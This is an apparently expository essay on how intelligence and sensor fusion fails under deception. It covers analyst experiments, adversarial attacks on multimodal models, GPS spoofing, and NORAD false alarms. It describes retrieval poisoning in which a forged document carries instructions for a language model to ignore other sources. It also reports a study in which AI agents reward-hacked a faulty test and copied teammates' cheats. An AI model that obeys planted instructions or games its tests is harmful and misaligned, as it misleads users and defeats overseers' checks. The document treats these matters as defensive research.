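Suppose a German analyst in 1944 has reports from three agents predicting a landing at Calais, and two observations that point to Normandy. If the analyst tabulates the contradictions and weights them equally, Calais has two against it and Normandy has three, so the analyst chooses Calais. This counts the agents separately, although Britain ran all of them. The analyst can fix this by adding a column to the table for a landing in Normandy with the agents under British control. None of the evidence contradicts that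 explanation, so it ranks first.

But a deception hypothesis will nearly always score well in ACH, which has no step for considering how likely deception was before the evidence came in. An analyst who always includes such a hypothesis could end up suspecting every defector.

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested this method, known as ACH, on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half were trained in ACH for half a day and told to use it, while the others worked however they liked. All of them had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as his language. According to probability theory, the most likely answer was the Conda tribe, at 46%.

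The training made almost no difference to the result. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose the Conda, or 36%, compared with eight of the 24 others who gave an answer, or 33%. With groups this small, ACH could have raised or lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points without the experiment reliably detecting it. There were clearer differences in how the analysts worked:

| What analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
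|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how useful each piece was | 80% | 32% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 64% | 100% of the 16 that could be checked |

Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's central rule, which is to count only inconsistent evidence. Most also counted evidence in favor, which is arguably more sensible because it discards less information. The trial is therefore better evidence of the effect of teaching ACH than of how ACH performs when analysts follow it exactly.

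The experiment's main limitation for studying deception is that Dhami and colleagues told the analysts the captured man had taken a truth serum, so the analysts knew all the facts about him were accurate. This made the answers easier to score, but it ruled out deception, where listing rival explanations might help most, as it did at Rabta.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used less reliable evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates online to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each case included two informants, graded for reliability and credibility as intelligence services grade sources. Participants first estimated how likely a claim with each grade was to be accurate, and the researchers compared their later judgments with these estimates. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not make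 the judgments more consistent. With or without it, participants changed their minds less than their own estimates implied they should.

People can thus give too much weight to repeated reports and too little to good evidence from different sources. Making them more skeptical in general would reduce the first error but make the second worse.

ACH also seems to do little about correlated evidence. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared it with a method based on Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities, and found that neither helped participants handle such evidence or made them more accurate. According to Karvetski and Mandel's summary, people using ACH tended to score two perfectly correlated facts as if they were independent, and did so more when the overlap was easier to see. In Bonn, by contrast, drawing attention to the overlap had helped. The difference is likely because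 ACH gives each fact its own row, and people who see two similar rows may copy the marks from one to the other.

Some earlier research was more favorable. Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, ran an experiment at military intelligence centers and concluded in 2000 that analysts would benefit from more structured methods (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). A 2008 trial by Lehner and colleagues, with only 24 participants, found that ACH made people without experience in analysis less likely to favor an initial belief, but did not have this effect on experienced analysts.

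A different kind of training has better results. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, taught 43 analysts to draw tree diagrams with whole numbers. The same method works for the earlier example of an agent who contradicts two other channels. Of 100 agents, 10 are under enemy control, and all 10 send the false location. Of the 90 honest agents, 18 send the same false location by mistake. So 10 of the 28 agents who send it, or 36%, are under enemy control.

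Before the lesson, 53% of the analysts always chose the answer they had given the higher probability, and afterwards 83% did. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and it tested the analysts immediately after the lesson, so it cannot show how long the improvement lasts. The method still has an advantage over ACH because it starts with how common controlled agents are, which ACH leaves out.

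### Tests with planted deception

*Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) proposes a way to look for deception using competing hypotheses. Software or analysts generate the enemy's possible plans, and a probability network links each plan to the evidence it should produce. The paper describes the tool's design but doesn't test whether people using it catch more deceptions.

In a closer test, reported in *Detecting Deception* (2001), Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues gave 24 partners from international accounting firms four cases based on real companies. The auditors did not know that the companies had committed fraud, and many failed to detect the manipulation. The few who consistently succeeded treated inconsistencies in the accounts as clues to the managers' goals and how they might have pursued them.

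Experience with ordinary audits was not enough, probably because auditors seldom meet serious fraud. Intelligence analysts may have the same difficulty. The result also fits Whaley's proposal to map enemy decoys, since both approaches treat a false item as evidence of the deceiver's purpose. But an auditor usually has much more complete records than an analyst studying a foreign army.

### One answer from a machine

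When a computer combines the sources, people may stop checking them, which researchers call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested this with students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had gauges that they knew were completely reliable. Some also had a computer that usually, but not always, announced when something needed attention.

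When the computer missed an event, students who had its advice responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer gave wrong instructions, students followed them about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted them. The gauges were a separate and perfectly accurate source, but the computer's advice made students use them less.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine even though other instruments showed it was working normally. Several later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. A commander who later asks such a pilot for a second opinion may hear the computer's error repeated as if it were an independent observation.

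What software displays can affect how much its mistakes reduce people's accuracy. Rovira, McGarrah and Parasuraman (2007) had people match weapons to targets in a simulated command post. One version of the software organized the relevant information, while others recommended what to do. When software that was usually right made a mistake, the recommendations reduced accuracy more than the organized information did. When the software was wrong more often, both reduced accuracy.

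Experiments with language models have found similar effects. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) asked people online to compare products using either an ordinary search engine or a language model that gave direct answers. People using the model were faster, and about as accurate as those using the search engine when the model's information was correct. When it was wrong, they relied on it too much. Highlighting the uncertain parts of the model's answers in color helped people catch substantially more mistakes.

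*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 308 people on factual questions, with answers from a language model. An explanation from the model made people more likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources made them less likely to accept wrong answers. The effect of links is encouraging for provenance records, although public sources are far easier to check than a secret agent's report.

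Links from an AI summary to its sources don't help a reader notice a report that the model left out. Heuer describes an experiment in which people, including experts, received a diagram meant to show everything that could go wrong in a complex system. Some received a version with whole branches missing and failed to allow for the gaps. A commander who reads a fluent AI summary may be just as unlikely to notice that it omits the one report that contradicts the rest.

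### Separate judgments and trained staffs

None of these experiments compared one office that processed all the reports with two that worked separately, but they provide better evidence for having analysts make their judgments separately. The 50 British analysts worked alone, and the probabilities each gave the four tribes usually added up to far more than 100%. Adjusting each analyst's figures to add up to 100% reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, and averaging those of only two or three achieved much of the benefit.

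Part of this improvement is automatic, because averaging makes even random guesses less extreme. But larger groups of analysts also ranked the tribes more accurately, while larger sets of random guesses did not, so the analysts must have made partly different mistakes.

Averaging people's judgments cannot remove an error they share, and using the same method may lead them to share errors. In the experiment by Karvetski and colleagues, combined judgments were more accurate before participants used ACH than afterwards, and the difference grew with group size. This would happen if ACH had pushed participants toward the same errors. Separate teams may therefore be less useful if an intelligence service trains them all to analyze evidence in the same way.

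Trained analysts differ from the students and online participants who took part in most of these studies. In one set of problems, counting only the evidence in favor of each explanation led to the wrong answer. Of 161 people at a British university, mostly students, 57% chose that answer, compared with 19% of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Two-thirds of the Dutch group balanced the evidence for and against, and most changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed.

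The Dutch participants saw a credibility label on each item, and a deceiver would try to make those labels wrong. The comparison does not show that training caused the difference, because military services select their analysts and the two groups differed in age and sex. The British analysts had only 14 months' experience on average. Experienced staffs have days or weeks to argue over a report and can ask for more information, which should help them. But unlike most online participants, they have careers and earlier assessments to defend.

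## Experiments on machines that combine several inputs

Many fusion programs now use neural networks, which learn from examples how to combine their inputs. Marzullo's algorithm has a proof of how many false sensors it can tolerate, but a learned model usually has no such proof. Engineers often hoped that using several inputs would protect the model anyway, because the true ones would outweigh a false one.

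### One altered input out of three

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested whether combining inputs protects a model when one of them is attacked. They used three tasks, each with three inputs. One model used the images, the motion between frames and the sound of a short kitchen video to identify the action. Another used a camera image, a depth map from a laser scanner and a depth map from a pair of cameras to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The third used a reviewer's words, voice and face to judge whether a movie review was favorable.

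Yang and colleagues altered one input, left the other two untouched, and looked for the most damaging change they could make within a strict limit. They used their exact knowledge of how the model worked to adjust the input in ten small steps, each pushing the model further from the right answer. In the kitchen videos, they could change the brightness of each point by at most 8 levels out of 256, which a viewer would barely notice. In the reviews, they could replace one word per sentence.

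With unaltered inputs, the standard model named 30% of the kitchen actions correctly, a respectable score given 126 possible verbs and 331 possible nouns. Altering any one of the three inputs reduced its score to zero. The two clean inputs still contained enough information for a better result, since models trained on those two alone scored between 22% and 26%, so a false third input was worse than none.

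When a model averages its inputs' scores, one altered input can outweigh the clean ones. In an invented example, three inputs each score the claim "there is a truck ahead," with positive numbers meaning yes. Two clean inputs give +3 each and the altered one gives −12. The average is −2, so the model reports an empty road. A majority vote would report the truck by two to one, because the altered input would count as only one vote however extreme its score. Yang and colleagues tested a model that averaged its inputs' scores, and its accuracy on kitchen actions also fell to zero.

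Yang and colleagues' defense adds two parts to the model. The first is an "odd-one-out" network, which compares the three inputs and estimates four probabilities, one for each input being the altered one and one for all three being clean. The second is a fusion layer with four small networks. Three of these each leave out a different input, and the fourth uses all three. The layer weights their results by the four probabilities, so if the camera image has a 95% probability of being the altered input, nearly all of the answer comes from the network that leaves out the camera. They trained both parts on altered inputs and tested the defense against an attacker who knew about it.

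| Task and altered input | Standard model, clean inputs | Standard model, attacked | Best earlier defense, attacked | Odd-one-out defense, attacked | Model with only the two clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, sound altered | 30.2 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| Finding cars, laser depth map altered | 93.5 | 1.6 | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Favorable or unfavorable review, words altered | 79.8 | 39.5 | 59.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

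The figures for kitchen actions and reviews are percentages of correct answers. The figures for cars are average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as the system finds more of the cars and raises fewer false alarms.

The new defense outperformed the best earlier one by 7.8 to 25.2 percentage points on action recognition and 19.7 to 48.2 on object detection. For sentiment, the paper's summary lists gains of 1.6 to 6.7 points, although the smallest gain in its detailed results is about 2.6. The gains over the undefended model were much larger. With clean inputs, the defense lowered performance by up to 3 points on object detection and caused no notable loss on the other tasks.

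The odd-one-out network worked best when its inputs overlapped. In the driving task, where all three inputs showed the same street, it was right 94% to 98% of the time. In the kitchen task, where sound and pictures often reveal different things, it was right 67% to 89% of the time, and it wrongly flagged an input in about a third of the untouched videos. Intelligence channels, like the kitchen inputs, often reveal different things. An agent who reports a general's intentions and a satellite that photographs his tanks may both be useful, but an analyst can compare them on only a few points.

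### Attacks since 2022

Newer models have the same weakness. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about a video by combining its pictures and sound with the text of the question. They added one carefully designed noise to the soundtracks and left the pictures unchanged. On one set of questions, this made up to 96% of the previously correct answers wrong.

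The same noise changed only 14% of right answers on a different set of questions, about musical performances. When Hussain and colleagues designed a noise for those questions, it changed 89%. Noises designed for one model also worked much less well on other models. An enemy who has a copy of a fusion model is therefore much more dangerous than one who has to guess how it works. However, Yang and colleagues found that an attacker did not need to know how a model combined its inputs.

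Defenses have improved, but *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, cites evidence that training a model to resist attacks on one input can weaken it against attacks on the others. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, found that inputs differ greatly in how easily an attacker can exploit them, and that an attack does more harm when it concentrates on the weakest. They trained a model to be less sensitive to its most vulnerable inputs and reported robustness gains of 11% to 22% on three datasets. *Safety in Embodied AI* also describes the first defense with a mathematical guarantee for models that take several kinds of input.

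Much of this research assumes that the attacker can reach only one input. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, describes eight attacks on a camera and three on a radar, but never combines the two kinds. This is a reasonable way to find weak sensors, but it cannot show what happens when an enemy deceives both sensors together.

### False positions and a missed obstacle

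Two studies of self-driving cars show different ways fusion can fail. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) examined the program that Baidu, a Chinese technology company, uses to work out a car's position. The program combines satellite positioning with motion sensors and a laser scanner that matches the surroundings to a stored map. It gives more weight to sources it rates as more certain, and it can discard a reading too far from its current estimate.

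This usually protected the car against false satellite signals. Even among the strongest possible attacks that Shen and colleagues calculated for one recorded drive, 71% moved the estimated position by less than half a meter. But the program's estimate was sometimes uncertain, for instance because of sensor noise, and a false signal then had more influence. The estimate could drift so far toward the false position that the program's test for bad readings began to reject the correct laser readings and let the false signal through.

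An attack of up to two minutes, with suitable settings for each of six recorded drives, pushed the estimated position off the road at least 97% of the time. These results were calculated from recordings, so they don't show how often an attacker could succeed in traffic. The failure resembles one at 12th Army Group in 1944, where an officer excluded reports that contradicted Ultra. A separate display of the raw satellite and laser positions would have shown them moving apart, even while the program gave a single position with high confidence.

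In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed objects, such as a slightly worn-looking traffic cone, whose shape made driving software miss them in both the camera image and the laser scan. The attack succeeded in more than 90% of tests using recorded street scenes. In a simulator, a car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and an ordinary cone in none. When Cao and colleagues printed an object and drove toward it with a real laser scanner, the software missed it in 107 of 108 frames.

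The camera and the scanner worked on different physical principles, yet the same piece of plastic fooled both. Comparing them would have made things worse, because their matching outputs would have supported the false conclusion that the road was clear. Battlefield decoys can also fool several channels at once, but they usually have to look convincing to a person. A driver could see the altered cone clearly, so human eyesight was still a useful independent check, as was a type of sensor that Cao and colleagues had not designed the cone to fool.

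Cao and colleagues knew how the software worked, which an enemy might not. But the objects still succeeded about 75% of the time against fusion programs they had not been designed for. An army gets some protection by buying a different program from its neighbor's, but less than it might expect.

### Reading each document alone

Language models can combine written reports, so they resemble an intelligence staff more closely than a car's sensors do. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds documents relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from all of them. A single forged document can do a lot of damage in such a system because, besides false facts, it may contain instructions to the model, such as an instruction to ignore every other document.

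*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an "isolate then aggregate" defense called RobustRAG. The model answers the question once for each document, or small group of documents, without seeing the others. A program then combines the answers. A forged document can corrupt the answer that uses it, but not the model's other answers.

If the model has to choose from a fixed list of answers, the program can take a majority vote. The result is guaranteed whenever the winner's lead among the honest documents is larger than the number of forged ones. Suppose ten documents might show whether a division is at Dover or Bristol, and every forgery supports Bristol:

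| Forged documents | Votes from honest documents | Votes after the forgeries | Is Dover guaranteed to win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dover 6, Bristol 3 | Dover 6, Bristol 4 | Yes |
| 1 | Dover 5, Bristol 4 | Dover 5, Bristol 5 | No |
| 2 | Dover 5, Bristol 3 | Dover 5, Bristol 5 | No |
| 4 | Dover 6, Bristol 0 | Dover 6, Bristol 4 | Yes |
| 5 | Dover 5, Bristol 0 | Dover 5, Bristol 5 | No |

Free-text answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG counts each keyword at most once per document, then prompts the model to answer again using the common ones. Another version builds the answer word by word, adding up the probabilities of each possible next word from the separate readings. No probability can exceed 1, so a forged document can't dominate the total the way an extreme score dominated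 the average in the truck example.

Xiang and colleagues put malicious instructions into one of ten documents. On one set of questions, a system that read all the documents together then answered 5% correctly, while the keyword version of RobustRAG answered 72% correctly. Both systems used the same language models and documents, so the comparison is a fair test of separation and capped voting combined.

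With one forged document in ten, the guarantee held for about 70% of multiple-choice questions but only 26% to 38% of those with short written answers. When half the documents were forged, it held for none.

The loss of accuracy depended on the task. Without an attack, RobustRAG's scores on short answers ranged from 3 points above the ordinary system's to 7 points below. On short biographies, which another model graded out of 100, it lost between 1 and 15 points. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) criticizes RobustRAG's performance on complex tasks and proposes looking for the largest set of documents that agree with each other, giving more weight to reliable ones. That should help with web pages, but a good double agent would also be rated as highly reliable.

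Isolation also makes it harder to find an answer that no single document contains. A model that read the intercept and the interrogation about the Bodenplatte attack separately would probably have answered "I don't know" both times. Xiang and colleagues could recover some accuracy by having the model read documents in groups of three, but this weakened the guarantee, because one forgery could then spoil a whole group.

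The guarantee also covers only the vote and doesn't ensure that the winning answer is true. If six of the honest documents repeat the same mistaken newspaper story, RobustRAG will protect the mistake. It also uses one language model to read every document, so all the documents share that step, as reports do when they pass through a single translation office.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) also supports examining sources one at a time. It found that language models could recognize fabricated statistics in isolation, but gave them as much weight as valid ones when combining several sources. Even mathematically impossible margins of error didn't reduce that weight, as long as the text sounded like competent analysis. The result held across six models and three professional fields. A fusion system could therefore check each report for internal errors before combining them,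 though this wouldn't catch a forger who made sure the numbers were consistent.

### Different models, same mistakes

A fusion system can avoid depending on one model by having several read the evidence, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options.

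Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because exam writers include tempting wrong answers, and two people might well choose the same one. But mistakes were more likely to be shared between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those built by different companies.

Later studies found similar patterns in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which model was right.

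Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel is worth. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

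The correct answer in Kohli's test was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of these "errors" may have been defensible readings. People also share errors. The same calculation for human annotators gave the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice the models' figure but well short of full independence.

Forecasting is closer to what intelligence analysts do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. By Kohli's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. One of the models, GPT-4o, is now old, but Kim and colleagues' results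 give little reason to expect newer models to be more independent.

Checking models in pairs can also underestimate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. Chen would have expected about 2.3% based on how often pairs of models failed together. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No method of choosing among the models' answers can solve a problem that all of them get wrong, so the highest accuracy such a method could reach on these problems was about 95%.

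An error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a study of rough numerical estimates. It flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, but removing them hardly changed the shared error. Errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model, and at 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models. Using different models was therefore better than asking one model repeatedly, though their errors were still far from independent.

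### A second reader from another family

A service might try to reduce shared errors by choosing models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the first model accepts a fraction p₁ of false claims, the second accepts p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept

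p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%. Replacing the second model with one from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the figure to 8.2%. But if the new model is slightly worse and accepts 25% of false claims, the figure is 9.5%, and the benefit almost disappears.

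The correlations in this example come from the study, but the error rates are invented. Across 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a second model from a different family lowered the correlation by about this much but had little effect on shared mistakes. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% under one way of measuring their judgments and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. A service choosing a second model should therefore give more weight to its accuracy on the subject than to who made it.

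Gorbett and colleagues also proposed a check that works when nobody knows the right answers. The user asks each model about two opposing claims, one of which must be true, such as "the northern force is larger" and "the northern force is smaller." If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the check cannot detect a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so a subtly wrong fusion system could pass.

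These studies measured mistakes that models make without tampering. An enemy who secretly alters one company's model has not necessarily altered another's, so a second model from a different supplier could expose the change even if the two models usually share their mistakes. The second model would be much less useful if both had been trained on the same poisoned documents.

### Agents that see each other's work

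Models that initially make different mistakes may lose that advantage if they can read each other's answers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over several steps. The agents had to write programs that would be checked by a set of tests, one of which was faulty and would fail a correct program. The rules prohibited writing code just to pass that test, and agents could report the fault instead.

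In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbors. There, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

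Many agents still cheated when the cheat they saw was labeled as wrong. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. People similarly have trouble forgetting a discredited report. An intelligence system could keep withdrawn reports in an archive for investigators but remove them from what its agents read.

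Warnings from honest agents worked better. In the networks, 30% of agents were cheating after several rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% were when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. The choice of model mattered even more. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So agents do not always copy what they see, and a service can test models for this tendency before choosing one.

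Programming may also encourage copying more than intelligence analysis would. An honest program always failed the faulty test, and the neighbor's code showed how to pass it. An agent estimating the size of an army gets no such immediate reward for copying a neighbor's figure. The 44% is therefore a poor guide to how often false assessments would spread, but the experiments are good evidence that six agents who have read each other's work should not count as six independent sources.

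A provenance record could show who had read what, but agents might not use it well. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models changed how much weight they gave information based on where it was said to come from, even without proof of its origin. A deceiver could exploit this by attaching a respected source's name to a forgery. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports that instructions meant to stop models from counting copies twice can also make them discount evidence that isn't a copy. The program that assembles the evidence could instead verify each source and remove copies before any model reads the evidence.

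These experiments differ greatly from intelligence work. Their inputs were kitchen videos, street scenes, exam questions and code, and the researchers knew or could look up the right answers. None combined an agent's report, an intercept and a photograph of the same place. The attackers could often study the model in detail, an advantage real deceivers lack. But they did not spend months building trust with accurate reports, as Garbo did, or read the victim's messages to learn which lies were working. A service could run a closer test by planting forged reports in a military exercise, then giving the same files to one system that reads everything together and another that reads each report alone.

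## Warning and fusion systems that were themselves wrong

Deployed warning systems have given commanders false information when no enemy was trying to mislead them. The best-documented cases come from NORAD, the American and Canadian command that warns of missile attacks, whose computers falsely indicated Soviet attacks in 1979 and 1980. Investigators could examine the computers afterward, which they can seldom do with an enemy's deception.

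NORAD's command post was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers combined data from infrared satellites and radars around the world, then sent warnings to three other command posts. One belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. The other two were in the Pentagon and at a reserve site in Maryland.

### A simulated attack

On November 9, 1979, displays at the command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning. At least ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that officers examined the raw satellite data and checked with the radar stations within minutes. Neither showed any missiles, so the officers canceled the alert.

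GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributes the alarm to test data that entered the live warning computers by mistake. Newspapers wrote that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an introduction to declassified records, disputes this. It reports that NORAD had been testing its computers with a simulated attack, which somehow passed into the regular display. NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be replicated.

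NORAD then built a separate $16 million test center with a working equivalent of the warning system, so engineers no longer had to test software on the live one.

### A 46-cent chip

The next false warning began at about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began changing some of the zeros to twos. SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, 200.

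SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) give three reasons why the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

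The staffs could check the sensors because the satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars sent data directly to all four command posts. SAC therefore had one display of data processed by NORAD and another of data that came straight from the sensors. The false missiles appeared only on the display of processed data. NORAD's own screens were correct, and it had no display of the data it was sending, so an inspector watching those screens would have found nothing wrong.

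SAC sent its bomber crews to start their engines despite the direct display, because the duty officer had orders to do so at any sign of attack. On June 6 NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The false missiles returned, and the crews started their engines again. SAC then told its duty officers to compare the two displays before ordering engine starts under most conditions. Hart and Goldwater defended the engine starts as prudent, since the crews would have had only minutes to escape a real attack and many more steps were required before any bomber could attack.

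NORAD changed the format of its test messages, added a display of outgoing messages and wrote software to check that each message matched the data behind it. The diagnosis remained uncertain because the suspected chip did not fail again in tests. Other faults remained, and GAO testified in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the false alerts could have been more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. During a test, direct access to the sensors might have helped less, because the direct display would have shown real launches and officers would have had to work out whether they matched the false ones.

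The command posts had much more practice with sensor mistakes than with computer errors. In 1979 they held 78 formal conferences about detections of possible threats to North America, and another 1,544 about routine detections. NORAD guessed that its computers and communications equipment produced false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of these errors before June 1980.

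### Sunlight on clouds

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported several missile launches from the United States. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the crew on duty checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. But the picture from the satellite's sensors, which the operators could view, did not confirm a launch. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false.

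Investigators later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Forden explains that the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected an unusual amount of sunlight. The crew's equipment check could not reveal the error because nothing had broken. The software was working as written, but its designers had not allowed for these conditions.

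Petrov had no second sensor. He compared the computer's conclusion with the image it was based on, and also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. That reasoning would have failed if the clouds had produced hundreds of false launches, and Forden thinks the Soviet Union might then have fired its own missiles.

Podvig considers the danger somewhat exaggerated. The alarm apparently went up the chain of command automatically, and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. The higher command centers had also recovered from a false alarm in January 1978, when the commander of a radar site ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting official. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the army's command center did not cancel the alarm until seven minutes before the supposed impact.

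### Two sensors that use different physics

American warning officers call their main safeguard dual phenomenology. According to the Jamestown Foundation, it requires two different information sources to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States launches a retaliatory strike. The usual sources are satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and radars, which detect the missile itself. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble exhaust in satellite data, but it produces no radar echo.

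The second confirmation takes time. Satellites should detect a launch almost at once, but the northern radars would detect a missile from the Soviet Union only several minutes into its flight of about 30 minutes. A missile from a submarine could arrive much sooner. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes another pairing, in which a sensor would detect a nuclear flash at the end of the track. Like the Soviet procedure, this gives very strong confirmation, but only after the first weapon has exploded.

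The rule protects against errors in the sensors much better than against errors in the computers that combine their data. To use invented figures, suppose satellites give a false sign of attack on one day in 1,000, and radars do the same for unrelated reasons. Both would do so on the same day once in a million days. Suppose also that, on one day in 10,000, a fault in the computer that combines their data creates a false attack with both satellite detections and radar tracks. About 99% of the false attacks that appear to satisfy the rule would then come from the computer. Better sensors would hardly reduce the number of these false attacks, which is another example of the 1/r ceiling.

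In November 1979 the officers avoided this problem by checking the satellites and radars directly. If they had used the warning computer to check whether both kinds of sensor agreed, a realistic simulation could have falsely shown agreement.

Hart and Goldwater also wanted the commander who decides whether an attack is under way to be separate from the one who responds to it. They noted that everyone they asked agreed, but that the idea had received little formal study.

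### What Maven combines

The American military's best-known AI fusion program is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video with software. The system now puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports on one map, where staff can also choose targets and assign weapons. Ukraine's Delta system similarly combines drone video and satellite images with reports from soldiers and civilians.

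More than 100,000 personnel use Maven Smart System, according to a Pentagon official in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). If two headquarters get their picture of a site from Maven, their agreement adds very little evidence that the picture is correct.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American commanders used Maven to identify important targets and help choose weapons in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder reports that Maven and Claude together suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not create targets directly.

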